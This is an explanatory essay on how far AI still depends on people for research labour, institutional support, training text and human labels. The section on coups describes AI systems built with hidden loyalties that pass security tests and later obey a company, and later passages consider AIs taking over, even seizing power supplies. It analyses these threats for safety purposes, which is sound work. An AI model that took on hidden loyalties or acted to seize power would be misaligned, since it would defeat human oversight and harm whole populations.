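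All of this depends on the extra code being useful. In an earlier METR trial, developers' finished work contained between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become 1.8 times as wordy, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to around 2. An increase of 4.4 is still more than a strict bottleneck would allow, but people also write code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. The code figures are decent evidence that researchers work around the bottleneck, but they don't show how much of it remains.

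Computing power can also speed up research without anyone working faster. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of progress depends on researchers' effective output to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. By this rule, making each researcher 2.8 times as productive makes progress only about 1.8 times as fast, so people's slowness does hold AI back. But Kwa says computing power is tripling every year, which multiplies the speed of progress by about 1.6 annually even if researchers get no faster.

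### Whether a slow step is a safe one

AI progress could be dangerously fast even if human involvement limits its speed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked forecasters whether six years of AI progress (2018–2024) could be compressed into two. They put the chance at 18% if AI systems came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. That would be a threefold speed-up, which Amdahl's law allows even if people still do a third of the work. Legislators and outside safety researchers would have a third of the time to respond, even though the laboratories would be far from replacing their staff.

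Some delays in AI research would remain even if no people were involved. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. A laboratory staffed entirely by AI would have to wait for the same experiments to finish. Such delays may usefully slow progress, but they do not make AI dependent on people.

The people doing the remaining 10% of the work might be checking a model for signs of deception or arguing about who gets which chips. Both take time, but only the first makes the next model safer. The pace argument therefore works best as a claim about how much time people will have. It doesn't show that they will use that time well.

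### Institutions that need people

The leverage argument holds that the leaders of companies and governments can't simply ignore the people who work for them as long as AI can't replace those workers. An employer who mistreats everyone will eventually have no staff, and a ruler whose soldiers go home cannot rule for long, so people can demand something in return for their work.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, agree that being needed protects people, so they worry about losing that protection. They argue that people keep society working in their interests deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also just by being necessary. This second influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. States pay for schools partly because they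 need skilled workers and capable soldiers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, investments that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan made for such reasons helped bring about democracy two generations later.

If AI does the work, this influence fades without any AI planning it. A company replaces its staff because its competitors have, and a government automates its offices because that saves money. Losing influence in one area then makes it harder for people to keep it in another. A company with large profits and few workers can lobby against the laws that protect workers. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would prevent poverty but leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

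Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but have less and less say in how the economy runs. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Either could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

### States that live on oil

Some states already need their citizens less than others. A government that lives on oil revenue, which political scientists call a rentier state, can keep taxes low. Kulveit and colleagues cite such states as evidence for their argument. Where taxes are low, citizens take less part in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the elites and the army loyal.

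Norway doesn't fit this comparison neatly. It was an established democracy when companies found oil in its waters in 1969, and it has remained one. Good institutions may be able to keep control of oil money if they exist before it arrives. But Norway has continued to tax its residents and has always needed them as workers, officials and soldiers, so its history doesn't show what happens when a state needs its people for almost nothing.

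Harsher oil states have not tested that either. Oil revenue can replace taxes, but even a dictator with enormous revenues needs police officers who follow orders, and has to avoid antagonising too many of their relatives. AI could take over work in the police and army as well as supply the revenue, so it might free a government from depending on its citizens more completely than oil ever has.

### Coups without soldiers

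A coup can fail because a few people refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but special forces units declined to storm the Russian parliament building and the attempt collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that advanced AI could remove this obstacle to coups.

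They describe several ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that person. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into military systems, so that the systems would pass the army's security tests and later obey the company. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until the group was strong enough to take over.

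A coup might need much less automation than a self-sufficient AI population would. The plotters only have to replace the people who would otherwise stop them. Miners and electricians could carry on as before, and AI's need for them would do little to protect an elected government.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers audit AI systems for hidden loyalties and enforce rules against misuse, and that governments buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. A carefully trained AI soldier might refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened conscript. But human soldiers can refuse whether or not their commanders want them to, while AI soldiers would have to be trained to refuse, and whoever controls the training might prefer to leave that out.

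### What might hold without economic need

People who are not needed for work often keep their rights. Most pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians seek their support because they vote in large numbers. Courts protect the property of people who have never had a job. Voting, law, ownership and custom might therefore continue to protect everyone after AI takes over most work.

Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these protections still rely on other people. A pensioner's vote matters because officials count it and soldiers accept the result, and a court order matters because someone enforces it. If machines do those jobs, the protections might survive, but they would need to rest on something other than officials' and soldiers' reluctance to break the rules.

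*The case for AI property rights* suggests that AIs might provide this support out of self-interest. AIs that own property benefit from a rule against taking anyone's property. Robbing people who had become economically useless would weaken the rule that protects AIs from one another. AIs could have this reason to follow the rule without feeling affection for people, sharing their values or even trading with them.

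Historical evidence only partly supports this idea. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) mentions the Portuguese inquisitors who targeted wealthy Jewish merchants and seized their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they could not recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower. Robbing one group did make business riskier for others, as the essay predicts, but the Inquisition continued because the Church gained from the seizures and the merchants bore most of the cost.

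In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes it worse and leave out the people who would organise against it. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, which could slow, redirect or reverse the spread of AI. The conflict might start well before AI could replace most workers, simply because people expected that to happen.

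A strike is powerful while the employer has no alternative, so people who resist early have much more leverage than people who wait until they have lost their jobs. Resistance is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly, but it doesn't guarantee that people would win.

### Whether mutual need favours peace

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think economic ties could also prevent a war between people and AIs. Unlike the pace and leverage arguments, theirs is about AIs that pursue goals, which could be of almost any kind.

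The argument starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a simple game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. Each side gets 3,000 points if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking scores higher whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1,000 each.

They propose solving this by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A grand treaty not to attack would offer little protection, since nobody would be left to sue after a betrayal. But people and AIs could make billions of small trades that courts can enforce, with both sides gaining a little each time. If the expected gains from future trade raise the value of peace above 5,000, attacking a peaceful partner is no longer the better choice. Peace is still not certain, because a side that expects an attack does better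 to attack as well.

The argument works only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people might, even if AIs become better at every job, because of comparative advantage. They imagine an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its own servers better than people can, but controlling the maintenance robots would use chips that it could otherwise use to find primes. It might therefore hire people to do the maintenance and pay them with something it can produce easily, such as a vaccine formula.

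The argument that trade would keep peace between AI and people works only if the AI is short of something people don't need to survive, such as chips. If it were short of energy, people would compete with it for that energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They also accept that the argument fails if human labour loses all value.

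Even in the favourable case, comparative advantage shows only that some trade would benefit both sides. People's pay might still not cover food and rent. Salib and Goldstein also count workers' deaths among the losses from war, but an AI that took power with little bloodshed would avoid most of that loss. So their argument, like the one that AI would not destroy people it needs, does little to rule out a takeover.

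### Keeping people necessary on purpose

If dependence protects people, they could try to preserve it. Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's research laboratory FAIR, propose something close to this for AI research in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They think developers should stop aiming for AI that improves itself without people and instead build AI that is good at doing research with them. They also think people should remain "always a necessary, but maximally augmented, part" of decisions in science, the economy and elsewhere.

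In practice, developers would write tests of how well an AI works with researchers at each stage, from choosing a problem to analysing errors, and then train models to do better on them. Weston and Foerster compare this to coding, where models improved a lot once developers concentrated on it. They expect co-improvement to be safer because people can steer at every step, and faster because people and AI are currently good at different things.

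Weston and Foerster's claim that co-improvement is the fastest method may well be true for now, although they argue for it without testing it experimentally. It is unlikely to stay true, because they themselves expect AI to surpass people at everything in the long run, and expect successful co-improvement to end in a system that can improve itself. Until AI research reaches supremacy, laboratories have a commercial reason to keep researchers involved. After that, keeping them involved slows research, so co-improvement would need the strongest defence once it was no longer the fastest method.

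Competition makes it hard for a laboratory to keep people involved, because it would soon fall behind rivals that don't. Suppose AI does its part of research 50 times as fast as people did. By Amdahl's law, a laboratory where people still do 10% of the work goes 8.5 times as fast as it did without AI, while a rival that has cut their share to 1% goes 34 times as fast. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure on countries, and note that the greater the disadvantage a restriction creates, the greater the incentive to evade it. They think limits on AI's influence would mostly be stopgaps, though possibly important ones.

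Competition doesn't always eliminate human involvement, however. Airlines compete fiercely on cost, but large passenger jets still fly with two pilots because regulators require it of every airline. A rule that applies to every competitor removes much of the competitive disadvantage of following it. This may be why Anthropic, as Fortune reported in June 2026, called for an industry-wide pause in AI development rather than pausing alone. No regulator has such authority over countries, so a rule between them would need an agreement that each side could check.

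Some kinds of dependence would be easier to check than others. A company could secretly drop a requirement for human approval, but a country that broke an agreement not to build robots for its power plants would need factories that others could see. Salib and Goldstein mention a more drastic option, a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources AIs value if AIs ever took over. This would make attacking people riskier for AIs, but the system could also go off by mistake.

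Preserving a dependence also means choosing who gets the leverage. If a laboratory could not function without forty particular researchers, those forty could stop it, but other people would gain influence only if the researchers chose to act for them. To protect a whole population, as Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, companies and states would have to keep needing very large numbers of people, which is the most expensive kind of dependence for them to maintain.

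## Human-made training data

More people supply AI with training text than with anything else. Anyone who has written a public web page, a forum reply or a product review may have contributed. A popular argument for AI's dependence on people is that AI learned what it knows from human writing, so human writing limits what it can become.

One version of the argument is that progress will stall when human-written text runs out, because better models need more of it and people have written only so much. Another is that a model that learns by predicting what people wrote can only recombine what people already know, however much text it is trained on. Both versions assume that machines cannot produce useful training data for themselves.

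### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate of how much text is available for training in *Will we run out of data?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion pages, containing roughly 510 trillion tokens of plain text. Much of this is too poor or repetitive to improve a model, so they counted only 10–40% as usable. They then multiplied the usable amount by up to five, because training a model on the same text several times can still improve it. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

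They projected that training datasets would keep growing about 2.4-fold a year. On that trend, they gave an 80% chance that a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate. The date would be earlier if developers train small models on unusually large amounts of text, which many do because small models are cheaper to run.

In an earlier forecast, from 2022, Epoch AI wrongly projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. It had assumed that about half of any good dataset must come from books, scientific papers and similar collections, which gave a stock of only 10 trillion tokens. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than such collections and that repeating text did little harm, so developers learned to use more of the text that already existed.

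The 2024 forecast has done better so far. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, and a year later Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion, according to a table kept by Epoch AI. That is a 2.4-fold increase, exactly as projected. At that pace, training sets would pass 300 trillion tokens in autumn 2027, slightly before the forecast's middle estimate. The table also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI disclosed only that it had used trillions of tokens, so this figure looks like an estimate from computing power. The leading American companies say little about dataset sizes. Anthropic's figure of "more than 10 trillion", for instance, is compatible with almost any view of how close the limit is.

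Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Elon Musk thought AI had exhausted all human-made data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes both claims. Plenty of text exists outside the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but training on private messages would violate users' privacy, and the extra text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. They also consider paying people to write more. Ten million people typing all day could produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

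Training repeatedly on the same text cannot make up for a severe shortage. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) tested a small model with only 5% of the ideal amount of text for its size. The model averaged 43.6% on nine tests after training on that text until further repetition stopped helping, compared with 48.4% when it had enough varied text. If new human text runs short, developers will need another source of variety.

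### Learning from play

AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, was an early counterexample to the claim that AI cannot exceed its human examples. The version that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 learned partly from records of games between strong human players. In 2017 its developer, DeepMind, replaced those records with self-play, in which a program generates its own training data by playing against itself.

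AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and random moves. To choose each move, it searched ahead through promising continuations suggested by its neural network. After each game, the program adjusted the network so that its suggestions came closer to the search results and it predicted the winner more accurately. A better network made the next search better, which gave the network better moves to learn from. After three days and nearly five million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

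This worked because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and determine who has won. Most writing can't be scored this way. A program could write a million letters of condolence, but it would have no way to tell which were any good. Villalobos and colleagues found synthetic data most promising in games, mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and were unsure whether it would be as useful for ordinary language.

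### Rewriting and generating text

To produce training text in ordinary language, developers mostly have a model rewrite something a person wrote. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a simple version, in which a model rewrites a real web document as a Wikipedia-style article. The rewrites average 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals. Because its output is partly random, the model can produce many different versions of the same document. The researchers then train a new model on a mixture of originals and rewrites, in a proportion they choose.

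The rewriting adds few facts, if any. But a model learns a fact better from several wordings than from one wording repeated, and it learns more easily from a clear explanation than from a messy web page. Developers can also rewrite text on a very large scale. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares instructions, source texts and rewriting models, and uses the best combination to produce a public dataset of 486 billion tokens.

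The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on synthetic training data for a large model. The company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for two training mixes, one of 10 trillion tokens and one of 20 trillion. About 6.5 trillion of the generated tokens were rewritten web text, 1 trillion were in languages other than English, and 0.8 trillion were code. The report does not give the synthetic share, but if all of these tokens went into the larger mix once, it was about 40%.

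Other developers disclose less. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model trained on 10.6 trillion tokens, including machine-written code reviews, explanations and translations between programming languages. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, reports 8.2 trillion tokens and mentions synthetic data from stronger open models. Neither report states what share of the training data is synthetic, and Anthropic does not disclose its share either. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, reports only a widespread belief that the newest frontier models rely heavily on synthetic data.

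Small models can do without ordinary human text in their training altogether. The French company PleIAs took 58,698 Wikipedia articles, about 80 million tokens, and expanded them into a dataset of almost 80 billion. *It's All Training* (2026) explains the process:

1. A leading model writes example questions, answers and chains of reasoning about some of the articles.
2. The researchers use these examples to train two smaller models, one to ask questions and one to answer them.
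3. The question-writer goes through every passage about a hundred times. Each time, it receives different random instructions about the difficulty, the style and the kind of person asking.
4. The answer-writer answers each question using the passage and a related one, and writes out its reasoning.

The researchers made a fifth of the questions absurd, ambiguous or otherwise unsuitable for a confident answer. A model trained without such questions would learn to answer every question confidently.

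A model with 600 million parameters (adjustable numbers) trained only on this data came within 4.7 points of Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3 on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones, after training on a small fraction as many tokens. It also beat two otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia itself and on educational documents by 11 to 17 points, even after those models had extra training in answering questions. But it did much worse than Qwen3 on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, as expected given that its sources were mostly encyclopedia articles. The largest model in the series is still far from the frontier, with 13 billion parameters, of which it uses about one billion at a time.

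### Models that set their own problems

A model can also invent problems instead of text. *Absolute Zero* (2025) applies something like self-play to programming, with one model both writing the problems and solving them. The model looks at a few earlier tasks, then writes a short new program and an input for it. A computer runs the program and discards it if it crashes, is unsafe or gives different results each time. Hiding the program, its input or its output then creates a problem, in which the model has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or work out the program from several examples of inputs and outputs.

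The computer then runs the code to check the pupil's answer, and the pupil gets a reward if it is right. The teacher gets no reward for a task the pupil always or never solves, and the largest reward for one it solves only occasionally, so the tasks become harder as the pupil improves. The resulting model did better on coding and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems people had selected.

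A later method called R-Zero, also from 2025, removes the computer's check. One copy of a model writes mathematics questions, another answers each one many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. This helped at first, but as the questions became harder, more of the answers counted as correct were wrong, and without an outside check the method could not detect these errors.

Developers need very little human-made material to train a model's reasoning abilities. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the reasoning of its R1 model with tens of millions of tokens of problems and answers from people, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of attempted solutions. *AI in 2030* therefore concludes that developers might run out of human text before 2030 but will not run out of training data.

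### Model collapse

The main objection is that errors could build up when models learn from other models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature that repeated training on generated data leads to what they called model collapse. According to Silicon Canals' summary, the rarer parts of the original data disappeared first, and later models became narrower and accumulated errors from earlier ones. In one test, each generation of a small language model trained on the previous generation's output, and the ninth responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits.

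A bell curve shows why this happens. Suppose someone fits one to people's heights, draws 100 heights from the curve, throws away the real measurements and fits a new curve to the 100. On average, the new curve's variance, the usual measure of spread, will be 1 − 1/100, or 99%, of the old one's, because it is measured around the sample's average instead of the true average. If the process is repeated, an average of about 37% (0.99^100) of the original variance remains after 100 rounds. A few runs that happen to stay wide raise that average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes that the variance eventually goes to zero, which makes every height the same.

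Larger samples greatly slow this loss. With a million heights per round, the curve would lose only about 0.01% of its variance in 100 rounds. Language models learn from trillions of tokens, so common words and facts are unlikely to disappear. But a fact that should appear about three times in a generated dataset has a 5% chance of not appearing, and if it is missing, no later model can learn it from that data.

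Developers can avoid much of this by continuing to use real data. If each batch of 100 heights includes some fresh measurements of real people, the variance no longer falls to zero:

| Real heights in each batch of 100 | Expected variance in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | falls towards zero |
| 1 | 66% of the original |
| 10 | 95% |
| 50 | 99% |

Studies of actual models have found similar protection. Shumailov and colleagues saw only minor damage when they kept 10% of the original text in every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports no collapse when researchers kept all the real data and added each generation's output to it. Each new batch is then a smaller share of the total, so it has less effect than the one before.

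Researchers still disagree about how much real data is needed to prevent model collapse. In June, Caswell (2026) reported in *The internet is full of AI slop* on research suggesting that even tiny amounts might be enough. Two months later, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warned that even a small proportion of synthetic data could cause collapse. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, some researchers think that keeping old data only delays the problem, and that each round of training may need new real data.

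Part of this disagreement is about the word "collapse". In the second row of the table, including one real height in every hundred keeps the curve from shrinking to a point, but a third of the variance is still lost. People could fairly describe this result as either avoiding collapse or suffering serious damage. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly notes that adding ever more synthetic data to the real data can make the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. That comparison matters less to developers who have run out of new real text and only want to know whether generated text is better than repeating the text they already have.

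Filtering is another remedy. If a program can reject wrong answers, as it can in *Absolute Zero*, the next model trains on answers that are better, on average, than those the last model produced. The check adds information that the model did not have. But a filter can only choose among the answers a model gives, so it cannot supply a true statement about a rare disease if no model produces one. PleIAs tries to avoid this problem by returning to the original articles for every question, so the generated text never becomes the only source for the next round.

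Developers also don't train models under the conditions that produce severe collapse. They still have copies of the web from before chatbots existed and can keep using them. But new human text is becoming harder to find. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on 10,000 English-language web pages collected in July 2026. They found signs of AI authorship on 10% of all pages, but on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The program mistakenly flagged about 1% of .com pages collected in 2021, far too few to explain the increase. Developers who want human accounts of recent events must now separate them from machine-written ones.

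### Direct and inherited dependence

The PleIAs models learned from machine-written text based on Wikipedia articles that people had written. The models that generated this text also depended on people. One was an unnamed frontier model, and others came from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, which had learned from trillions of tokens of mostly human text. The PleIAs models therefore depended little on human writers directly but heavily on them indirectly. *Absolute Zero* also depends on human writing indirectly. The "zero" refers to the number of problems that people supplied, but the procedure starts with a language model already trained on human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of the game.

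Inherited dependence affects what a model knows. A generated dataset can combine facts in new ways and explain them better, but according to Silicon Canals, it cannot restore local knowledge or minority-language usage that the original models never learned. A subject that people rarely wrote about before 2022 may therefore remain a weak point for many generations of models.

AI's dependence on human-made training data gives people almost no control over it. Living writers can refuse to publish, put their work behind a paywall or sue, but they cannot remove what models have already learned. If everyone stopped writing tomorrow, developers could train the next model on old archives and generated text. If the archives disappeared too, existing models could still generate textbooks to train new ones, with some loss of quality. Developers would have to start again without human writing only if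 all the models were also lost, and nobody has built a general language model that way.

### Where data is still scarce

Much of what people know and do never reached the public web. Text about repairing a pump is easy to find, but a robot also needs to know how hard to grip the wrench and what to do when it slips. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article on the market for high-quality training data, describes how Mecka AI collects such knowledge. The company pays ordinary people to wear sensors and record themselves on their phones making coffee or repairing equipment, and turns the recordings into training data for humanoid robots. Sequoia led a $60 million investment in the two-year-old company, which was valued at $500 million. Robots could eventually record their own attempts, but only once enough of them are at work.

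Specialist fields also have too little public material. 姚 mentions medicine, law and precision manufacturing, and gives an example of how few people may be needed to fill a gap. To find patients with a particular type of breast cancer, experts at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center wrote eight rules for classifying medical records and labelled 3,200 records by hand to test the rules. A program from the company Snorkel AI then applied the rules to the other records. The final model identified the cancer type correctly 93% of the time. The experts' work was essential, but the amount of it no longer grew with the size of the dataset.

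The shortage also differs by language. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of global web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. In science, the missing data is often measurements. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold, which could not have learned to predict the shapes of proteins without databases of structures that researchers had measured in laboratories. More text, from people or machines, would not have replaced those experiments.

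### How much of the dependence is gone

Developers no longer strictly need new human text to train AI on problems that a computer can check, or to train small general models. Nobody has published a test of how much worse frontier models would be without it. Developers still want it, however. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a July 2026 article on AI companies buying second-hand books in bulk, reports single orders of 1,000 to a million books, and booksellers whose sales had grown fivefold within months. These purchases are good evidence that human writing is still better or cheaper than generated text for some purposes, but weak evidence of strict dependence, since a company would buy books for even a modest improvement.

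AI still depends almost completely on human writing, but this dependence offers little protection because the writing already exists. A shortage of new human text could make AI progress slower and more uneven, but it is a poor reason to expect progress to stop. The argument that AI needs people to supply the content it learns from has failed for games and for problems with checkable answers, but remains plausible where only experience or an experiment can supply what is missing. A shortage of human text would also be a weak safeguard because it would hold back coding least, and coding is one of the skills AI most needs to take over its own development.

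## Human labels and judgement of answers

A label is a person's judgement about an example, such as that a photograph shows a heron, that an email is spam, or that the first of two answers is better. Pretraining on web text teaches a model to continue both sound and dangerous medical advice, so it needs something else, such as labels, to teach it which to give.

Another dependence argument is based on AI's need for human judgement. If only people can tell a good answer from a bad one, AI needs them to judge its work and cannot improve much beyond the point where they can no longer tell the difference. Over the past fifteen years, developers have handed more and more of this judging to machines.

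### From labelled photographs to ranked answers

Researchers began releasing ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, in 2009. Workers on Amazon's online marketplace Mechanical Turk eventually sorted more than 14 million pictures for it. In 2012 a neural network trained on 1.2 million of these pictures recognised objects far better than earlier programs, and labelling grew into an industry. One of its largest firms, Scale AI, began with "an army of contractors" who labelled text and images, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025).

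OpenAI's CLIP model showed in 2021 that much of this sorting was unnecessary. It learned from 400 million web images and the text that appeared with them, and it matched the accuracy of a well-known older network on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's training labels. CLIP still depended on people, who had written the text for their own reasons. People also chose the categories and labelled the pictures used to test the model.

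Chatbots were harder, because the web seldom shows two answers to the same question with a note on which is better. Developers therefore turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works like this:

1. People write some example answers, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each of many new questions, and people rank them.
3. Researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings.
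4. The reward model scores a much larger number of answers, and training adjusts the chatbot towards the kind that score well.

The reward model gives each answer a number. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

When a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer each one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. When a person picks the answer that the model rated less likely, training raises that answer's score relative to the other's.

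OpenAI needed only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, and ranking nine answers produced 36 pairwise comparisons. With this method, people judged a sample of examples instead of every one. They still made every comparison in that sample, and the reward model could only extend their preferences to new cases.

### Written principles in place of rankings

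Anthropic went further in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes how to train a relatively harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. The developers wrote a short list of principles. The model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. The rewritten answers became training examples. Then a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better. These choices, called AI feedback, trained the reward model, as people's rankings had before.

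People stopped reading and ranking harmful answers, which is slow, unpleasant work. They still wrote the principles and ranked answers for helpfulness, and Anthropic said the method only partially replaced human feedback.

By 2025 AI feedback had spread to helpfulness. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains how DeepSeek built its reward model for general questions using an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the researchers kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly ahead. They still had to choose the questions, write the judging instructions and decide how big a gap counted as clear.

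### Rewards from automatic checks

For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek also did without a judging model. Its experimental model R1-Zero learned to reason from verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check. A program compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or ran its code against a set of tests. An equally weighted second rule rewarded it for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked solutions at this stage, and the check did not cover how it reached its answers.

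R1-Zero attempted each question 16 times, and training compared the attempts with one another. Each attempt received an advantage, a number that determined how strongly training encouraged or discouraged it:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the reasoning in the four right attempts more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

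The program graded about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each. At two minutes per attempt, grading them would have taken one person almost 90 years of full-time work. R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human entrant's.

People still supplied most of the problems and the correct answers, though they no longer demonstrated or judged solutions. DeepSeek had a model write programs that generated tests for contest coding problems, but discarded any test that known correct solutions failed. R1-Zero also started from a model that had read 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of worked mathematics. Guo and colleagues mention that some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the starting model may have learned from other models' reasoning as well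 as from people's.

R1-Zero is strong evidence against the claim that AI must copy human solutions. It is weaker evidence about problems that nobody can solve, because DeepSeek already had the answer to every training question. But checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. A person who could never find the factors of a 200-digit number can use a computer to multiply two proposed factors. A model can therefore learn to do things that its judges cannot, provided they can recognise success.

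DeepSeek did not release R1-Zero as its main product, because its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style. A model produced more examples by imitating theirs, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained R1 on about 800,000 selected answers and on rewards from both automatic checks and reward models.

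| Test | What scores it | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | a known answer | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | a known answer | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| IF-Eval (explicit instructions) | a program | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | another model | 24.7 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (difficult requests) | another model | 53.6 | 92.3 |

The extra work barely changed the mathematics scores, but it greatly improved how well the model did what users asked. The comparison can't separate the annotators' contribution from that of the models that helped them, but it suggests that human judgement, whether direct or copied, mattered least where a program could check the answers.

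### What experts are paid to write

AI companies pay people more than ever to judge answers, which they would have little reason to do if machines could judge everything. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising that rate to attorneys in October for work with no client involved. Scale AI also moved from mass labelling towards contractors with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced training.

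Many of these experts now write tasks and rubrics instead of ranking answers one by one. A rubric lists what a good answer must contain. A tax lawyer's rubric for a memo might give points for finding the right deadline and warning about a missing document, and deduct points for citing a case that does not exist. Once the lawyer has written the rubric, a model can apply it to thousands of attempts without the lawyer judging each one.

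Companies also buy practice environments, which are copies of business software where agents can make mistakes without harming anyone. In *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, Lazarus (2026) compares them to flight simulators for agents learning to use programs such as Excel and Slack. Mercor, a three-year-old company that finds experts for AI developers, bought the environment maker Deeptune in July because Mercor's customers wanted both the environments and the tasks to run in them.

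Spending on human labels has grown quickly. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents seen by The Information. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products build on. Sacra, a private-market research firm, estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion at the end of October 2026. Benzinga's *Surge AI Quietly Hit $1B Without Outside Money* reported that Surge AI, a competitor, had passed $1 billion a year by the summer of 2025. Scale told Forbes that it made just under $1 billion in 2025, up from $870 million, but its growth is weak evidence of spending on labels because it had by then shifted investment from labelling to building AI applications for large organisations.

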